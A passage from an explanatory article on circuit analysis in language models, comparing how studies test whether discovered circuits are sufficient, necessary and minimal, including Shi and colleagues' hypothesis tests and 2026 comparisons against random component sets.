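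Hardness results describe how the required computation grows in the worst case, so an exhaustive search is still possible when there are few enough candidates. He and colleagues tried all 10,296 pairs of heads in each of five small language models, using a score based on swapping activations between prompts. Exactly one pair passed the threshold in each model. This firmly supports a claim of cardinal minimality, but only for a given threshold at a given moment in training. In one model, accuracy on the task stayed between 97.3% and 99.2% over the last 250,000 training steps, while the best pair's score crossed the threshold twice. The size of the smallest circuit therefore changed with hardly any change in behavior.

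### Recovering a family of minimal circuits

A network can have more than one subset-minimal circuit for the same behavior. The XOR network has five: v₁ alone, and the four pairs with one part from {v₂, v₃} and one from {v₄, v₅}. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that in real models, too, circuits with little overlap can be sufficient for the same task. To find out which parts a behavior could occur without, a researcher needs to see all the subset-minimal circuits.

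Tsui and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a program to find the whole family. The program proposes sets and learns from the reward it gets for each one. If the reward is the same for every sufficient set, the program proposes large sets, because they are the easiest to get accepted. If the reward is higher for smaller sets, it learns to propose the smallest one repeatedly. Tsui and colleagues prove that no reward based on each proposal separately can avoid such failures in general.

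They therefore score proposals in groups. Under a monotonic standard, accepting a set implies that every larger set containing it would also pass. A proposal gets credit only for the larger sets that no other accepted proposal in the group accounts for. If the proposals in the toy model are {a, b}, {a, b, e} and {c, d}, then {a, b, e} gets no credit, because every set that contains it also contains {a, b}. The other two get credit because each accounts for sets that the other does not.

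On eight logical formulas with about 18 minimal sets each, the method found two thirds of them. The best alternatives, which rewarded each proposal separately, found about a quarter. Tsui and colleagues then applied it to the smaller Qwen3 model, which has 476 attention heads and MLP layers, on multiple-choice questions from ten school and professional subjects. They show the complete families for three subjects:

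| Circuits found | Median size | Components in at least one circuit | Components in every circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

A researcher who found only one of the 14 circuits for the first subject would list about 55 components, perhaps seven of which would appear in all the other circuits.

The variety may partly reflect the prompts used in the search, since some components may have been kept because they fit those particular prompts. A circuit passed if it scored at least 80% of the way from the fully replaced model to the intact one. On new questions from the same subjects, the circuits averaged only 38%, slightly less than the 42% for circuits from one-at-a-time pruning.

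"Minimal" here means only locally minimal, because Tsui and colleagues checked each circuit by removing its components one at a time. They found that adding components to a circuit in this model usually breaks it, so a circuit of 55 components could contain a much smaller one, just as the five XOR parts contain v₁. Testing all 1,485 pairs of components would at least reveal any two that can be removed together.

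## Testing six published circuits against random ones

Most of the verdicts so far depend on a chosen threshold. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit keeps 87% of the model's score, and counted a head as relevant if it could change the score by 1%. These numbers don't show how well an arbitrary circuit would have done. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) instead applies the same five statistical tests to six circuits. Three of the tests compare a circuit, or one of its edges, with random alternatives.

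Two of the six circuits are hard-coded. A compiler called Tracr turned short programs into transformers, so the researchers knew the correct circuits in advance. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes what proportion of the tokens are "x". Other researchers had found the remaining four circuits in trained models:

- **Induction:** a two-layer model with no MLP layers continues a repeated sequence. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", for example, it should predict "ley".
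- **Indirect object:** this is Wang and colleagues' circuit in GPT-2 small.
- **Greater-than:** GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- **Docstring:** a four-layer model with no MLP layers predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function.

Shi and colleagues treated each circuit as a set of edges between attention heads and MLP layers. To knock out an edge, they usually replaced the activation it carries with the one from a corrupted prompt. In the greater-than task, the corrupted prompt has 1901 in place of 1973, so almost any year could follow. For the induction circuit, they replaced the activation with zeros instead.

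### Five tests and what rejection means

Each test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may contradict. If the observed result would be very unlikely under that assumption, the researcher rejects it. Shi and colleagues set the significance level at 0.05, so a test should wrongly reject a true null hypothesis at most 5% of the time.

| Test | Question | Null hypothesis | If rejected |
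|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Does the circuit do as well as the model? | The circuit beats the model on 40% to 60% of inputs | The two are not equivalent, so the circuit fails |
| Independence | Does knocking out the circuit remove everything relevant? | The damaged model's scores are unrelated to the intact model's | Something relevant remains, so the circuit fails |
| Minimality | Is this edge needed? | Removing it changes the score more than removing an idle edge does, over 90% of the time | The edge is unnecessary, so the circuit fails |
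| Sufficiency | Is the circuit closer to the model than random circuits are? | It is closer less than 90% of the time | The circuit passes |
| Partial necessity | Does knocking out the circuit do more harm than knocking out a random one? | It does more harm at most 90% of the time | The circuit passes |

The first three are the strict tests. They correspond roughly to sufficiency, joint necessity and minimality as defined earlier. None of the five checks completeness under partial knockouts.

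The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores by how much. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every input would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half the inputs and far below it on the rest would pass. An exact copy of the model would also fail if the formula were applied literally, because it never outscores the model. Shi and colleagues therefore counted the hard-coded circuits, whose scores match their models' exactly, as equivalent without running the test.

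To test independence, they measured how closely the damaged model's scores follow the intact model's across inputs. They then shuffled one set of scores many times to see how strong a relation arises by chance. A circuit can pass this test even when the damaged model can still do the task. For example, if the damaged model scored exactly 3 on every input, it could still do the task, but its scores would be unrelated to the intact model's.

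### Inflated circuits

A test of minimality needs to know how much the score changes when a researcher removes an edge that does nothing useful. The circuit itself can't provide this, because nobody knows in advance which of its edges are idle. Shi and colleagues solved the problem by adding edges that are almost certainly idle:

1. Remove one edge from the circuit and record the average absolute change in the score.
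2. Go back to the full circuit and inflate it by adding a random path from input to output, with at least one new edge.
3. Remove one of the new edges, chosen at random, and record the change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get 1,000 such changes, or 10,000 for the two circuits in GPT-2 small.
5. Reject the null hypothesis for the edge in step 1 if it beats significantly fewer than 90% of the added edges.

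Testing more edges creates more chances of a false alarm, so the significance level for each edge becomes stricter as the circuit grows. With 50 edges, each one is tested at a level of 0.05/50, or 0.001. A circuit fails if even one edge is unnecessary by this standard.

The comparison depends on the added edges contributing nothing. If a circuit is incomplete, as Wang and colleagues found theirs to be, a random path may restore a useful connection. Removing that connection would then change the score, making the test harder for the circuit's own edges to pass. If the added edges do almost nothing, a circuit edge can pass with only a tiny effect.

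### Results of the strict tests

| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs on which the circuit wins) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded, both | Pass (scores identical) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (below 0.001) | Fail |

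The hard-coded circuits pass all three tests, the induction circuit passes two, the docstring circuit passes one, and the two circuits from GPT-2 small pass none. Shi and colleagues mark these results with ticks and crosses, and their caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis. That must be a mistake, because the induction circuit has a tick for independence with a p-value of 0.669. In the text, they count a retained null hypothesis as a pass, and the table above does the same.

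The docstring result is less certain than it looks in the table. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues write that only the induction and hard-coded circuits are minimal, and that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the added ones. In the main text, they call the docstring circuit minimal but say that some of its edges can be removed without harm, because the added edges all have effects close to zero. If the appendix is right, the docstring circuit passes none of the strict tests.

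To see how much the failures of minimality matter, Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit one after another, starting with those that had the least effect. The greater-than circuit could lose about 50% of its edges and stay as close to the model as before. The indirect-object circuit could lose about 20%, although its score did not change steadily as edges were removed. They cite the negative name movers as one reason, since losing an edge that supports one of those heads can raise the score.

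### Why passing is weaker evidence than failing

A circuit passes a strict test when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, which can happen just because the sample is too small. For example, a circuit that beats its model on 30% of inputs, outside the allowed range of 40% to 60%, passes the equivalence test with 3 wins out of 10 (p ≈ 0.44) but fails with 30 wins out of 100 (p < 0.05).

The 0.05 level limits how often a good circuit fails by chance, but not how often a bad one passes. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study this second kind of error for the equivalence and independence tests. The error matters most for the induction circuit, which passed the independence test, because the induction data consist of only 40 sequences of 300 tokens. The measured dependence was 0.001 for that circuit and, after rounding, 0.000 for the greater-than circuit, which failed.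 These values are not directly comparable across tasks, but they show that passing or failing does not by itself indicate how strong the dependence is.

The hard-coded circuits show that a correct circuit can pass. The missing control would test deliberately spoiled circuits in the same two models, each with a needed edge deleted or an idle edge added. The share of these that pass would be an estimate of the unknown error rate.

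### Comparison with random circuits

For the two looser tests, Shi and colleagues built 100 random circuits at each size by adding random paths from input to output until there were enough edges. A circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of the 100. The threshold is 96 because a circuit that beats only 90% of all such random circuits would reach 96 wins about 2% of the time, but would reach 95 about 6% of the time.

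The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly closer to the model than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The docstring and induction circuits were closer than random circuits with 30% of the edges. These circuits are therefore far from arbitrary, even though they fail most of the strict tests.

However, even a much larger random circuit can perform far worse than the published one if it lacks a single essential edge. If a random circuit included each edge independently with a probability of 90%, it would contain all of a given set of 50 edges only about 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a random circuit contains the whole published one. If the published circuit accounts for all of the model's performance on the task, random circuits should match it about as often as they contain it. The induction circuit fits this prediction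 better than the docstring circuit does.

Their "sufficiency" is also a weaker claim than the sufficiency described earlier, because a circuit can outperform every random circuit and still fall well short of the model.

The partial necessity test compared each circuit with random circuits of the same size from two sources. Knocking out any of the four circuits from trained models did more harm than knocking out random circuits made only of edges outside that circuit. When the random circuits could use any edge in the model, three of the four passed and the docstring circuit failed. This second comparison is harder to pass because a random circuit may include some of the published circuit's own edges.

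### When knocking out everything does less harm

Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger, expecting that at some size knocking one out would do more damage than knocking out the published circuit. This never happened for the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, where even knocking out the entire model did less damage.

The replacement values probably explain this. When every edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt, the output is exactly what the undamaged model computes on that prompt. In the indirect-object task, the corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so the logit difference between the two names should be around 0. Knocking out only the circuit leaves the other edges carrying information from the original sentence, so later components receive a mixture of the two sentences and the output may favor "John".

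Harm is measured as the squared distance from the intact model's score. Suppose the intact model scores 3.5, the fully knocked-out model scores 0, and the model without the circuit scores −1. The squared distance is 12.25 for the fully knocked-out model and 20.25 for the model without the circuit, so removing the circuit appears to do more harm than removing everything.

Shi and colleagues considered another explanation, that every edge in the circuit is essential and removing any of them already does all the possible damage. Their results count against it, since they could remove a fifth of the indirect-object edges and half of the greater-than edges with little effect. The anomaly also disappeared when they used zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, which suggests that the corrupted prompts cause it. They conclude that the damage from a knockout is not enough by itself to judge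 a circuit.

As with the first MLP layer, a large drop can therefore mean that the knockout pushed the model toward the wrong answer. Reporting the signed score next to the score of the fully knocked-out model would reveal this, and would also show when the floor is not zero. In *Query Circuits*, both random circuits and the complements of the discovered circuits scored about 0.1 to 0.2 on two multiple-choice benchmarks, so a complement that scores 0.15 there is no better than a random circuit.

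### Minimal in one paper and not in the other

Wang and colleagues concluded that the indirect-object circuit is minimal, and Shi and colleagues concluded that it is not. Both can be right, because they tested different claims:

| | Wang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a part | An attention head | An edge |
| What else is missing from the circuit | Any other heads the experimenter chooses | Nothing |
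| Replacement value | Average over three-name sentences | Activation from a corrupted sentence |
| Standard for a part | Changes the score by at least 1% of the model's | Changes it more than 90% of idle edges do |
| Result | All 26 heads pass | Some edges fail |

The first difference alone can produce opposite verdicts. Suppose a head sends its output to two later heads, and only one of them uses it. The head is necessary, because removing it would lower the score, but removing its edge to the other later head would change nothing. So a circuit whose heads are all necessary can still contain many unused edges.

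The second difference is also enough, as the set {a, b, c, d} in the toy model showed. In the indirect-object circuit, some edges of the eight backup heads would probably fail a test that doesn't knock out anything else first.

Shi and colleagues' test is closest to local minimality as Hadad and colleagues define it. It is more lenient, though, because an edge can pass even if removing it shifts the score only slightly and leaves the circuit sufficient.

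The 20% of edges that can be removed may still be needed for completeness. Before deleting them, anyone who wants to predict how the model behaves without its name mover heads should check whether the edges belong to backup heads.

### Automatically found circuits in newer models

Several studies from 2026 repeat the comparison with random sets, though not the strict tests, on circuits that a program found. Seth and colleagues, who built the CircuitKIT library, searched for indirect-object circuits in six models with EAP-IG, a gradient-based method. They scored each circuit in two ways, once with activations from corrupted prompts in place of everything outside it and once with zeros. They also divided its score by that of a random set of the same size:

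| Model | Score with corrupted activations | Score with zeros | Ratio to random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.000 | 0.698 | 2.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.914 | 0.542 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 0.346 | 7.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.244 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.000 | 0.799 | Undefined |
| Phi-2 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 3.2 |

The Gemma circuit has a perfect score in the first column but scores only 1.2 times as high as a random set, so the perfect score is little evidence that the search found the right components. The ratio is undefined for Qwen because the random set scored zero or less, as it did for all six models on the greater-than task. Ratios are hard to compare between models because a random score close to zero can make a mediocre circuit look excellent. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how many random sets do as well as the circuit.

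A circuit can also beat random sets without matching the published one. Another search method in the same library found a circuit in GPT-2 small that scored 0.894 with corrupted activations and 1.000 with zeros. None of its 15 highest-ranked components, 12 of which were MLP layers, was among the 15 published heads that Seth and colleagues used for comparison.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* reports much larger margins. In four models, the discovered circuits scored between 85.6 and 93.5 percentage points higher than random sets of edges, measured at the size where each circuit first reached 85% of the model's performance. But a random set of edges may contain no complete path from input to output, and without one it could not do any task. Random circuits built from whole paths are therefore a fairer comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that even sets of individually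 high-ranked edges can lack a complete path.

A random set can also be little better than an empty one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which studies how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, drew its random heads from the same layers as the circuit. In one test, the intact model's margin for the right answer was 0.55. The margin fell by 0.28 with the circuit, by 0.65 with a random set and by 0.69 with no heads at all, so beating the random set was hardly more demanding than beating an empty circuit. The random comparison was still useful in another test, where a random set of the same size did no worse than the proposed circuit. The paper does not claim that its set of heads is minimal.

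Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, made circuits small enough to test exhaustively by changing the models. The method repeatedly removes the least important edges and trains a small add-on to reproduce the original outputs through the edges that remain. Across eight models, removing the resulting circuits did far more damage than removing equally many random edges:

| Task | Median accuracy, intact | Without the circuit | Without random edges |
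|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Docstring | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The indirect-object figure is close to the 0.50 that guessing would give. A more demanding control replaced each head that feeds the output with another head from the same layer, and 30 of 32 circuits then did no better than chance.

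Nineteen of the circuits from retrained models had at most 13 edges, so Senthil Kumar could test every subset of each. Eleven were subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller set of their edges worked. Seven of the other eight had only one to three removable edges, and in the eighth, 3 of the 12 edges were enough. Circuits of matching accuracy in the original models were too large for this test, so the exact results apply only to the retrained models, which usually gave the same answers as the originals. In the median circuit from the original models, 0% of edges lowered accuracy by at least five points when removed alone. The indirect-object circuit's idle edges are therefore not unusual.

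Random sets are also a weak comparison because knocking out any important component will do more damage than knocking out a random set, whatever task the component serves. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this by also knocking out the circuits of other tasks. The study used six tasks and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, and its random sets had the same number of heads and MLP layers as the circuit. For five of the six tasks, including indirect object identification, knocking out the circuit clearly did more damage than knocking out a random set. The exception was a Boolean logic task.

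By that standard, most of the circuits are necessary but hardly specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, knocking out a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than knocking out another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks shared 56% of their combined components on average, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task shared only 23%. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, 14 of them MLP layers.

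Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points. But they varied from prompt to prompt, and the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for a single prompt. The indirect-object task was again an exception, because knocking out its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.
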